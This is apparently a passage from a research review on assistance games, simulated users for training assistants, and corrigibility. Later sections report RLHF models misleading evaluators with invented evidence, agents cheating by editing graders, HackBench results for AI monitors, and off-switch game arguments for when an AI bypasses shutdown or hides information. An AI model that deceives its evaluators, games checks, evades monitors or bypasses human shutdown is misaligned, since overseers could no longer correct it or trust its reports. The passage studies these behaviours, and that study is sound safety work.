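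The site has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and each holds one of ten block types, including air. Both players can move, place blocks, break blocks or do nothing. The pair gains 1 point for each correct placement or removal and loses 1 for each wrong one. Some kinds of help, such as digging out the foundation, require little knowledge of the house, while others, such as adding the final decorations, require a lot.

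The researchers first kept a simulated person's behavior fixed and used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to look for the assistant's best response to it. The assistant learned to do nothing. It contributed 0% of the house, and the simulated person placed and broke about as many blocks as when building alone.

Early in training, the assistant scores better by doing nothing than by building on its guesses, because it knows almost nothing about the house and most of those guesses are wrong. If it is right 20% of the time, each block it places earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, whereas doing nothing loses no points. It could do better by watching the person before building, but to discover this it would have to learn to predict the house and to act on its predictions at the same time. The score is also noisy, because it depends on the person's actions as well as the assistant's.

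The researchers tried scoring the assistant only on its own blocks and adding a separate incentive to place the right ones, which raised its contribution to 7.2%. They warn that the change in scoring could be dangerous, because an assistant that earns points only for its own blocks may gain by preventing the person from placing any.

### Four predictions and a search

AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can look ahead because it has the rules. The building assistant can't do this directly, since the next position depends on what the person does and the score depends on a house that is hidden from it. Its network takes the history of the game as input and produces four outputs to fill these gaps.

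- The *policy* output gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The *value* output estimates the total reward from now on.
- The *goal* output gives, for every position on the site, the probability of each type of block in the finished house.
- The *human action* output gives a probability for each thing the person might do next.

Before it moves, the assistant uses these outputs to simulate many possible continuations, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation goes as follows.

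1. The search picks an action for the assistant, as described below.
2. It draws an action for the person from the human action output and works out the new position.
3. It scores both actions by averaging over the houses that the goal output considers possible. If a position is 70% likely to be wood, placing wood there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't examined before, where the value output estimates the remaining reward.
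5. It adds up the rewards along the path and updates the average score of every action on it.

In step 1 the search chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1 + N(h,a)}$$

Here h is the history, Q is the action's average score so far, π is its probability according to the policy output, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried two actions a total of 16 times. The first has an average of 0.6, a probability of 0.5 and 15 tries, so it gets 0.6 + 0.5 × 4/16 = 0.725. The second has an average of 0.4, a probability of 0.3 and one try, so it gets 0.4 + 0.3 × 4/2 = 1.0. The search tries the second action next, although its average score is lower. After the last simulation, the assistant favours the actions the search has tried most often.

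Training pushes the policy output towards the choices the search made, and the value output towards the rewards the pair earned. The other two outputs are trained to predict the person's next action and the real house. A simulation can supply the correct house for every game because the program assigned it. With real users, somebody would first have to find out what each of them wanted.

With the same simulated person, the new assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of actions the person took from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so the search had mainly been useful for training the assistant. A version without memory of earlier moves contributed nothing.

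### Eighteen recordings of five people

These results take the simulated person as given. To find a better one, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people. In half of them, an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. They then compared eight simulated people of three kinds. Two were reward seekers, which were given the blueprint and learned to build the house by reinforcement learning. Three were imitators, which learned to predict what the recorded people did. The other three combined the two approaches, starting from an imitator's predictions and searching for actions that earn reward.

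The table shows both reward seekers and the best stand-in from every other kind. The second column is cross entropy, which measures how poorly a stand-in predicts the actions of real people building alone, so lower is better.

| Stand-in | Cross entropy | House finished after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Reward seeker (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
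| Imitator | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitator with search | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The reward seekers build much faster than people and predict them badly. The imitator is the best at predicting the next action, but it builds too slowly because its errors accumulate. One odd move puts it in a situation that the recordings don't cover, where its next guess is likely to be worse. Adding search keeps the errors from accumulating. The researchers could also adjust how closely the combined model followed the imitator. It finished 82% of the house in ten minutes when it followed more loosely and 65% when it followed more closely.

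They trained an assistant with each stand-in and tested it with all eight. Assistants that had practised with reward seekers did worst, and those that had practised with a searching imitator did best overall. So the best predictor of people's next actions was not the best model to train with, as Milli and Dragan had also found when robots infer goals.

Five people is a very small sample, and four of them had played Minecraft before. The search makes up for the small sample by assuming that people are trying to finish the house, which is safe here because the experimenters told them to. A developer who wants to simulate someone choosing a career or writing a eulogy can't rely on a similar assumption.

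### Sixteen builders

The searching imitator, standing in for the person, took 245 actions to build a house alone and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built 26% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues compared this with an assistant that had learned to predict simulated builders and then to imitate the experienced helper in the recordings. The simulated person still needed 241 actions with that assistant.

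Sixteen people then each built one house five times, first for practice and then alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. The order of the last four builds varied between participants. They rated the imitation-trained assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test). Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

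The study is good evidence that an assistant can learn from a stand-in based on five people and then help sixteen others. It is weaker evidence of how the approach compares with the methods developers use now. The imitation-trained assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to copy, and the study didn't include an assistant trained with RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF usually compares single responses, and that more than half of the assistant's actions are movements. An annotator would struggle to say whether moving left is more helpful than moving up.

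The objection to comparing single steps is fair, but annotators can compare longer clips, as they did in the delivery game used by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. Until someone tries this in the building game, the claim that assistance games train better assistants than RLHF is supported only by argument.

### Practising conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how to train a language model in this way. Messages replace blocks, a second language model plays a person with a task, and a third judges whether the conversation accomplished it. Several teams have built similar systems, which differ most in what they reward.

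Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward each reply for its effect on the whole conversation. For a candidate reply m, the program continues the conversation for a few turns with a simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, and scores the result. The reward is the average over such continuations:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}\left[R^*(\text{conversation so far},\ m,\ \text{later turns} \mid g)\right]$$

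Here g is the user's goal, which the assistant can't see. R* is a score for success at the task, minus a penalty of up to 1 for the amount of text, plus a score between 0 and 1 that a language model gives for qualities such as engagement.

Suppose a user asks for a wedding speech without saying whether it should be funny or solemn. A speech that suits her is worth 1, each draft carries a penalty of 0.3 for its length, and a short question carries a penalty of 0.05. If the assistant asks first, it scores 1 − 0.05 − 0.3 = 0.65. If it writes a draft at once, it scores 0.7 when it guesses right and 0.4 when it guesses wrong and has to write a second draft. If both tones are equally likely, writing at once averages 0.55, so asking is better. Once the assistant is more than 83% sure of the tone, it should write the speech without asking.

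This leaves out the engagement score, which is meant to encourage useful questions but can also produce needless ones. If the judge adds 0.1 to conversations that contain a question, asking scores 0.75, more than drafting does even when the assistant is certain what the user wants.

In simulated tests, Wu and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way with the same model merely prompted to ask questions. They report that task performance improved by an average of 18.5% in relative terms. For the version with the highest engagement scores, the share of maths problems solved rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 11% to 13%. Engagement rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 in document editing, though training had rewarded engagement directly. The better evidence comes from 201 people who wrote documents with anonymous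 assistants. CollabLLM raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

M R and colleagues reward an assistant only for the information it gets by asking questions. They start with a detailed description of a photograph, hide between 1 and 15 of its details and turn the rest into a short request. A simulated user with the full description answers only what the assistant asks. The assistant gets one question per hidden detail, then writes a description of the picture. If that description contains 7 of 10 hidden details, the reward is 0.7.

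After training, the assistant recovered 78.2% of the hidden details in new pictures, compared with 27.7% before. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered about 14% both before and after, so the improvement came from asking questions rather than better guessing. It was less good at deciding when to stop asking. When allowed up to twice as many questions as there were hidden details, it stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

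The assistant then worked with 76 people, who looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a picture like it, and answered questions until they wanted to stop. With the trained assistant rather than the untrained one, they answered 2.8 questions per round instead of 4.9, took 440 seconds instead of 534, and got pictures that were closer to the photograph. The improvement over their first request was small, at 0.016 on the researchers' similarity scale, but about twice the 0.0085 achieved with the untrained assistant. The trained assistant's questions were also about 21 words longer, and people read and wrote 267 words per round instead of 195. M R and colleagues did not compare their method with other ways of training an assistant to ask questions.

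In programming, a reward can come from running the code. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces AutoInteract, which turns programming tasks that already have automatic tests into conversations. In each one, a simulated user reveals the requirements gradually, changes some of them or reports a bug, while the tests stay the same. To keep the tasks possible but hard, a conversation goes into the training data only if a strong model usually passes the tests after reading it and the model in training usually fails.

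Li and colleagues build their simulated users from records of real programmers working with coding agents. A language model reads a conversation up to some point and writes the user's next message. A second model compares that message with what the real user wrote, and the system uses the comparison to revise its instructions for playing users. The system also writes a profile of each real user, covering how vague they are and how often they object or change their minds. It then invents more profiles, using only combinations of traits it has found in real people.

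On programming problems whose requirements arrived over several turns, training with AutoInteract raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 23.0% to 43.2%. Ordinary training on the same tasks, with all the requirements given at once, raised it to 36.7%. A 27-billion-parameter model started at 37.2% and reached 38.0% with ordinary training and 50.6% with AutoInteract.

AutoInteract involves a little less interaction than its name suggests. In each training example the conversation is already written, and the model adds only the final reply. It can learn to use what a user has told it, but it gets no practice in drawing the information out. The tests also used simulated users, who had to do more correcting after training than before. On tasks reconstructed from real coding sessions, the larger model's solve rate rose from 34.9% to 38.5% with training, while the measure of the user's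 correction effort rose from 2.9 to 3.4 per task. Perhaps the trained model attempted more and so gave the user more to correct, but a programmer might still find it more tiring to work with than the original.

### Users who are too easy to help

Most simulated users are language models trained to be helpful assistants and then told to act like people. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue that this training makes them bad at imitating users, and report that better assistants made worse simulated users. Real users write as little as they can, phrase things confusingly and reveal what they want a piece at a time. An assistant playing a user tends to be clear, orderly and cooperative, and it seldom ends the conversation.

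Naous and colleagues instead trained a model to simulate users. Using about 344,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, they trained it to produce the user's messages, given a rough summary of what the user wanted. The model, UserLM-8b, predicted real users' words far better than an assistant of the same size did. Its opening messages were also about as varied as those of real users, scoring 95% on a measure of how rarely words recur, compared with 94% for real users and 74% for GPT-4o. Starting from a raw language model worked better than starting from one already trained as an assistant.

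An assistant's score can depend on which model simulates the user. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of coding and maths tasks when another assistant model played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The case for UserLM-8b as the more realistic simulation rests on how well it predicts real users' messages. The lower score alone doesn't show that it is more realistic, because a simulated user that garbled the task would also lower the score.

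An overly cooperative simulated user also changes which behaviour scores higher in training. In the wedding speech example, without the engagement score, suppose the assistant is 80% sure that the user wants the speech to be funny. Drafting at once averages 0.64 and asking first scores 0.65, so asking is slightly better if she always answers. But if half of real users ignore the question, the assistant has to draft anyway and loses 0.05 for asking. Asking then averages 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.62, which is worse than drafting at once. An assistant trained only with users who always answer will therefore ask real people questions that it should have skipped.

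M R and colleagues tried to allow for this with an impatient simulated user, who stops answering at an unpredictable point. If the assistant may ask up to B questions, the chance that the user stops by question b is (b/B) to the power 1.5. With ten questions, about 35% of users have stopped by the fifth. The researchers thought an assistant trained this way might learn to ask the most valuable questions first. When tested with impatient simulated users, however, it recovered 65.9% of the details, while the assistant trained with patient ones recovered 69.1%.

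Real people's patience also differed from the simulation's, which ran out at a rate unrelated to what the assistant asked. Real people answered fewer questions when the questions were better, possibly because they felt they had said enough. M R and colleagues suggest tying simulated patience to how much the user has left to say.

### What realism is worth

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such faults matter for training. The researchers trained several copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant with the same algorithm, reward and judges, and varied only the simulated user. Three of the simulated users were assistants role-playing as users, with increasingly elaborate set-ups. The fourth used the same underlying model, fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat.

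The table compares the trained assistants with the original. The win rates come from WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, with language models as judges. The other columns give the judges' average scores out of 100 for conversations with two of the simulated users.

| Simulated user in training | Win rate against the original | Score with the basic role-player | Score with the fine-tuned user |
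|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | – | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Basic role-player | 55.4% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Role-player with real opening messages | 59.9% | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| Role-player with personalities | 61.3% | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.5 |

A developer who tested these assistants only with the basic role-player would conclude that all four training methods work equally well. The differences appear when the simulated user is harder to deal with. They also grow as a conversation gets longer, because an assistant trained only with orderly users encounters more and more unfamiliar situations.

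The results with people were similar. 283 participants worked on a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing, and chose between two assistants' replies at each turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the basic role-player to the original 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance, even though that training had raised the assistant's score with the role-player by 20 points. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the original 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time.

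Suh and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in the trained assistants when they used stronger models to role-play the user. A larger model fine-tuned to simulate users did produce a better assistant, which had a 75.0% win rate against the original on WildBench. The researchers suspect that a stronger assistant model writes more fluently but no more like a user, while a larger fine-tuned model captures more of how users really write.

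CollabLLM also used an assistant playing the role of a user, yet training with it improved satisfaction among real people in a study that Suh and colleagues based their own on. Several differences could explain this. Wu and colleagues told the simulated user to copy the style of earlier user messages, penalised long conversations, scored the finished work against a reference as well as asking a judge, and trained a larger assistant. A good reward may compensate for a mediocre simulated user, but nobody has varied the two separately in a test with people.

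How realistic a simulated user needs to be also depends on the task. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, the fine-tuned user gave an advantage of 12.9 percentage points over the basic role-player in creative writing, measured by how many of the judges' requirements the assistant met, but there was no significant difference in maths or programming. Li and colleagues found something similar in programming. Replacing their carefully built users with one fixed set of instructions lowered the average score only from 34.0 to 32.0, whereas no longer running the code to check the training data lowered it to 25.0. When tests can show whether an answer is right, the simulated user mostly has to supply the requirements, but its reactions have to be realistic when success depends on how the user responds to a draft.

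A very artificial user did produce an assistant that helped real people in the picture task, but the experiment had made those people resemble the simulation. They had the photograph in front of them throughout, so they knew exactly what they wanted and could answer any question about it. Someone who asks for "a nice picture for the living room" has no such photograph to check. M R and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to people whose preferences are uncertain or still developing.

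All the stand-ins that did well still depended on people. Suh and colleagues needed a large archive of real conversations, Li and colleagues needed records of real programmers, and AssistanceZero needed its 18 building sessions. Simulation lets a system get far more practice out of a limited amount of human behaviour.

### Comparing a stand-in with the people it replaces

Suh and colleagues compared simulated users only with one another. To find out what is lost by training without real people, researchers would have to add a group of assistants that practise with real users and keep everything else the same.

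The fairest way to compare these methods is to give each the same amount of human time, say 1,000 hours. One assistant would spend those hours practising directly with people. A second would practise with a simulated user trained on 1,000 hours of recordings of people, for as long as the researchers' budget allowed. A third would get ordinary RLHF, with annotators comparing answers or whole conversations for 1,000 hours. This would also supply the comparison missing from the Minecraft study. Repeating the experiment with 100 and 10,000 hours would show whether simulation is mainly useful when human time is scarce.

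New participants would then test all the assistants on tasks of their own, without knowing which was which. Some should arrive with a clear goal and others with only a vague one, since the existing studies mostly gave people a goal or asked them to pick one from a list. The test should also include requests that need no clarification, to reveal assistants that have learned to ask questions even when they don't need to.

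Such a study would have to be large. Suh and colleagues collected at least 450 choices for each pair of assistants, enough to detect a preference of 58%. Reliably detecting a preference of 52% would take about 4,900 choices, or nearly a thousand people making five each, and more if each person tends to keep choosing the same assistant.

The recordings would also go out of date during the experiment, because people adapt to the assistant they are using. Participants in the picture study, for example, stopped sooner with the better assistant. A simulated user trained on conversations with an old assistant therefore can't show how people will treat a new one. Suh and colleagues name this as a limit of their method and suggest retraining the simulated user as the assistant changes. The experiment should therefore include a version that reserves part of its 1,000 hours for making new recordings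 as the assistant changes. If that version did as well as the assistant that practised with people, and the version with only old recordings did worse, developers could use simulated users for most of the practice, as long as they kept recording real ones.

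## Does a shared goal keep the AI honest and correctable?

An AI's score often depends on what a judge thinks of its work, whether it practises with real people or simulated ones. An AI that successfully hides an error can then score as well as one that fixes it. Supporters of assistance games hope to avoid this by tying the AI's reward to what the person it helps actually wants. The AI would then gain nothing by fooling her, and it would have a reason to let her stop it.

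### What approval rewards

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when human approval is the training target. They trained two kinds of 7-billion-parameter model. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers knew which outputs were correct, so they could count the evaluators' mistakes.

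For the questions, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of such arguments and the other to Chatbot Arena votes. The table compares each language model before and after RLHF. The last row covers only tasks that the model got wrong both times.

| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
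| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs judged correct | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs barely became more correct. With the specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance, although they used their full three minutes both times. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. After training, they were consistent and cited convincing but invented evidence. The programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote. One passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

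Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, rather than for human ratings, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The result therefore shows what a model learns from a check as shallow as the one people carry out. With only ten evaluators, it was also barely significant (p = 0.049). But when the researchers rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The problem evidently came from rewarding work for looking correct, not from reinforcement learning itself.

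They also tried to catch the misleading programs with a detector based on a model's internal activity. A similar detector had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but on the RLHF model, the detector did little better than guessing.

### Catching a research agent that cheats

Those models are small and old by now. Current research agents usually get their scores from a program instead of a person, but they can exploit the same gap. Li and colleagues describe agents that built training data around held-out test questions, and others that submitted a ready-made model instead of the one they were told to improve. The evaluation group METR saw agents stop training the moment they reached the target in a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR needed the contest's human maintainer to tell such tricks from real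 progress.

A researcher who works with such an agent can't read everything it does, so she may ask a second AI to monitor it. HackBench, a test that Li and colleagues built, measures how well this works. It contains 169 records of agents working on 13 machine-learning tasks. The median record has over a million characters and 264 commands, and only one of those commands is a cheat, such as editing the grading program to keep the best run instead of the average. The monitor must list every cheating command.

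Precision is the share of the monitor's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of cheating commands it flags. F₁ is their harmonic mean. If a monitor flags the only cheating command along with two innocent ones, its precision is 33%, its recall is 100% and its F₁ is 50%.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9% |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
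| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 56.6% | 54.1% | 52.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.7% | 54.6% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2% | 57.9% | 50.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 44.7% | 38.4% | 39.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% | 32.3% |

On an average record, the best monitor misses more than a quarter of the cheating, and about three in ten of its flags are false. HackBench can't show how often agents cheat, because a language model inserted the cheating into 128 of the records. In early trials, agents had rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it. Every record contains a cheat, so the test also doesn't measure false alarms on honest work, and a monitor that raised many of them would be of little use. The ranking may also favour GPT-5.6 Sol, because it chose the candidates for the 41 natural cases and any cheating it overlooked at that stage was left out of the test.

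If a cheat goes undetected, the next model can learn to repeat it, because developers use scores like these as rewards in training.

### The off-switch game

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where sharing the person's goal leads an AI to expose its own failures. An assistant installs software on a machine that keeps no error log, and the installation works half the time. If the person then runs an experiment, the pair gains 1 point if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment would average 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 points, so she won't run it. If the assistant switches the log on, she runs the experiment only if the installation worked, and the pair averages 0.5 points. Under RLHF, by contrast, a model may have reason to hide error messages, since they can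 lower its ratings.

The same reasoning can lead an AI to let itself be stopped. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot with a plan that may be good or bad for the person. The robot can carry out the plan at once, bypassing her off switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also show her the plan and wait while she decides whether to let it proceed or switch the robot off.

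Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. If the person always judges correctly, she allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot should wait because she knows something it doesn't. If lightning, rather than the person, switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to protect itself.

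Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability p. Waiting is worth

$$0.6 \times 10(1-p) - 0.4 \times 10p = 6 - 10p$$

This falls to 2 when p is 0.4, so above that the robot should bypass her. More generally, let q be the robot's probability that the plan is good. Acting is worth 20q − 10 and waiting is worth 10q − 10p, so waiting is better than acting when

$$p < 1 - q$$

When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot should leave the decision to the person as long as she is less likely to be wrong than the robot would be if it went ahead.

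Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person, and that it gains if its plan could either help or harm the person. They don't think a robot should always wait, though. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. Making the robot doubt everything would make it defer more, but a robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants makes worse choices for the person. The model also assumes that asking has no downside. If an interruption took 5 points from her, waiting for even a faultless person would be worth 1, and the robot would act.

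### A robot that is sure and wrong

An AI needs the right kind of doubt about what people want if it is to stay correctable, and that is hard for a designer to ensure. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works through cases where a design mistake removes the incentive to obey. In one example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. In one game in ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong and the AI works with 2 + 52θ. It then expects the risky action to earn either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it goes ahead whatever the person says. It also ignores an order to shut down, because under its formula no value of θ would make shutting down better. In the 5% of games where the sign is wrong and θ is 1, the pair loses 50 points. This lowers the average score by 2.5 points per game, when the best possible outcome is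 only 2.

Carey adds that a wrong prior can have the same effect. Using the earlier numbers, suppose the evidence supports a 60% chance that the plan is good, but the robot's prior has left it 99% sure. The robot will wait only for someone who errs less than 1% of the time. If the person errs 5% of the time, the robot acts at once and earns 2 on average, when waiting would have earned 5.5.

In Carey's game, hard-coding obedience to the shutdown command works only if the AI cannot get around the button. The person then orders the safe action, shuts down any AI that does otherwise, and averages 0.9. If the AI can reach the risky outcome by a route that avoids the button, a faulty one will take it. Giving the AI a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. A reward exactly equal to what it expected to get by continuing is better, but the AI will still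 avoid the button if doing so brings even a trivial gain.

Designers can test for some mistakes. Carey discusses a proposal in which the AI follows orders for a set number of steps, then checks whether its model of the person predicts those orders. But an AI protected against one kind of mistake can still be impossible to correct after another. Carey would rather rely on something smaller, such as one verified shutdown module, than on getting the entire prior and reward function right. This objection is strong because people need an off switch most when the design has gone wrong, but the AI's incentive to respect it depends on the design being right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede part of the objection when they warn that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct.

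### An AI with nothing left to learn

Even a robot with a sound prior becomes more confident as it learns. At 60% confidence, it defers to anyone who errs less than 40% of the time, but at 95%, it defers only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time. Once it has learned all it can, it may have no reason to defer to anyone.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) attributes this argument to MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, which aimed it at CHAI, Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. The post illustrates it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, so it might well ask, but this uncertainty gives it no reason to let anyone stop it from making paperclips.

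Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch even before it has finished learning, then learn what it needs and decide. If its own investigation would give the wrong answer with probability e, the same arithmetic as before makes this plan worth 6 − 10e. The robot therefore prefers it to waiting whenever it trusts its own investigation more than it trusts the person.

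One reply is that the person should want this. If the robot's probabilities are accurate, it bypasses her only when doing so gives her a better result. An AI needs correcting only if it has learned the wrong goal, and that happens only if it started with a bad prior or a bad model of her. On this view, learning adds no new problem to the one Carey described.

The reply is sound, but it removes much of uncertainty's appeal. Uncertainty was supposed to protect people from a badly specified goal, but it does so reliably only if the AI's starting assumptions are good enough to lead it to the right one. People may not be able to tell from the outside whether an AI's confidence is justified, so they would want to keep the switch either way.

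### Hiding things for the person's own good

A perfectly rational person and a correct prior aren't enough to keep the AI correctable if the person and the AI see different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code that suits one version or the other, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

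| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she can't tell which code it has. On version 1.0 the average payoff from running the code is −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is +2, so she agrees, and the pair's overall average is 1. They do better if the AI runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code. When asked, she still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the overall average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. So the best AI for her bypasses the off switch half the time, even though they share a goal and she never makes a mistake.

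If the AI could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that can tell the person everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But in some games, giving the person more information, or letting the person and the AI exchange a limited amount of information, makes an AI that plays optimally defer less often.

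Emmons and colleagues find that an AI that shares a person's goal may also hide information from her. In one example, a person wants to install one of several versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which versions will work with her other software. It can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list she sees. If four are available and only one works, she would pick the right one from the full list a quarter of the time, so the best assistant hides the other three.

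If she knows that the assistant hides exactly the versions that won't work, she learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception because a person who knows the AI's policy can still form accurate beliefs, but few users know an AI's policy that well.

Another of their examples is harder to defend because the assistant shows a person something false to learn what she prefers. She is choosing between two computers for a job, both with ordinary processors. The assistant will later have to choose for her between an ordinary machine and one with graphics chips, so it displays one of today's machines as a graphics machine and watches which she picks. She loses little today because she has only a weak preference between the two real machines, and the assistant makes better choices for her later.

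Human error can give an assistant another reason to withhold information. Suppose a user must choose between two settings. The wrong one is worth 0 and the right one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual would show her the right setting's exact value, while a short summary would only identify the right setting, so she would know just its average value of 4. If she chooses with β = 1, she averages 3.93 points with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so an assistant that maximizes her average score withholds the manual. The gap is small, and it depends on people making more mistakes when less is at stake.

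Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to hide or fake anything for an otherwise rational person if each can talk freely to the other. This answers much of the objection for assistants that use language, but not all of it, because the proof assumes that messages take no effort and that both sides understand them. Emmons and colleagues expect neither assumption to hold reliably in practice. A designer could forbid hiding altogether and accept a slightly lower score. This would help in practice because a person who notices a missing item can't easily tell whether the AI removed it to help her or to cover up a mistake.

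### From an ideal player to a trained one

Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if people can correct it or shut it down. The theorems support the claim that an ideal player of an assistance game is corrigible under certain conditions. *Human Control* (2023), for example, proves a guarantee about shutdown, assuming that the AI knows what the person has observed and that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown. The theorems can't show that training produces such a player, because they start with an AI that already maximises the person's reward.

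AssistanceZero's simulation could base that reward on the real goal, but with real users the reward has to come from something that a person or a program can check. The AI may then learn to satisfy the check instead of the goal, as the models of Wen and colleagues did. Their comparison with models rewarded for true correctness is encouraging, but they could make it only because they already had the answers.

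Developers could also train for deference directly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Paul Christiano's suggestion that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could plausibly make corrigibility a stable product of training. It also mentions Thornley's proposal to give an AI preferences that are neutral about how long it keeps running. Neither idea requires the AI to be uncertain about its goal.

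The off-switch game predicts when each kind of AI should defer, so an experiment could tell them apart. Researchers would train AIs in different ways, then give them new tasks with an off switch that never appeared in training. The person would be wrong 10% of the time. An AI that has learned to play the assistance game should wait for her when it is 60% sure of its plan and bypass her when it is 95% sure. One that has learned deference as a habit should wait both times. One that has learned to win approval might wait only when she could find out if it didn't. To test honesty, researchers could give each AI an error log that the person can't see and record whether it reports errors that make its own work look bad.

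Only the first pattern, together with honest reports, would be good evidence that training had produced the player in the theorems. The pattern would have to persist through further training on other tasks, and the AI's confidence would have to match how often it was right. The researchers should then plant a false belief that makes the AI 99% sure that a harmful plan is right. An ideal player would carry out the plan over the person's objection, while the AI with the habit would stop. A developer who expects to make mistakes might therefore prefer the habit, even if it sometimes stops an AI that was right.

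## Do people and AI systems get better by working together?

An AI that accepts correction protects people from its mistakes, but it doesn't necessarily make them better at their work. Supporters of co-learning and co-improvement expect both parties to become more capable by working together. Suppose a cook and her assistant take 60 minutes to make dinner in January and 40 minutes in March. The cook may have become faster, in which case she would also be faster alone. The assistant may have become more useful, in which case it would also help a different cook more. Or the two may just have got used to each other, in which case they would lose the 20-minute saving if either changed partner.

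To tell these apart, researchers have to test the pair together and each partner separately, before and after the joint work.

### What researchers have measured

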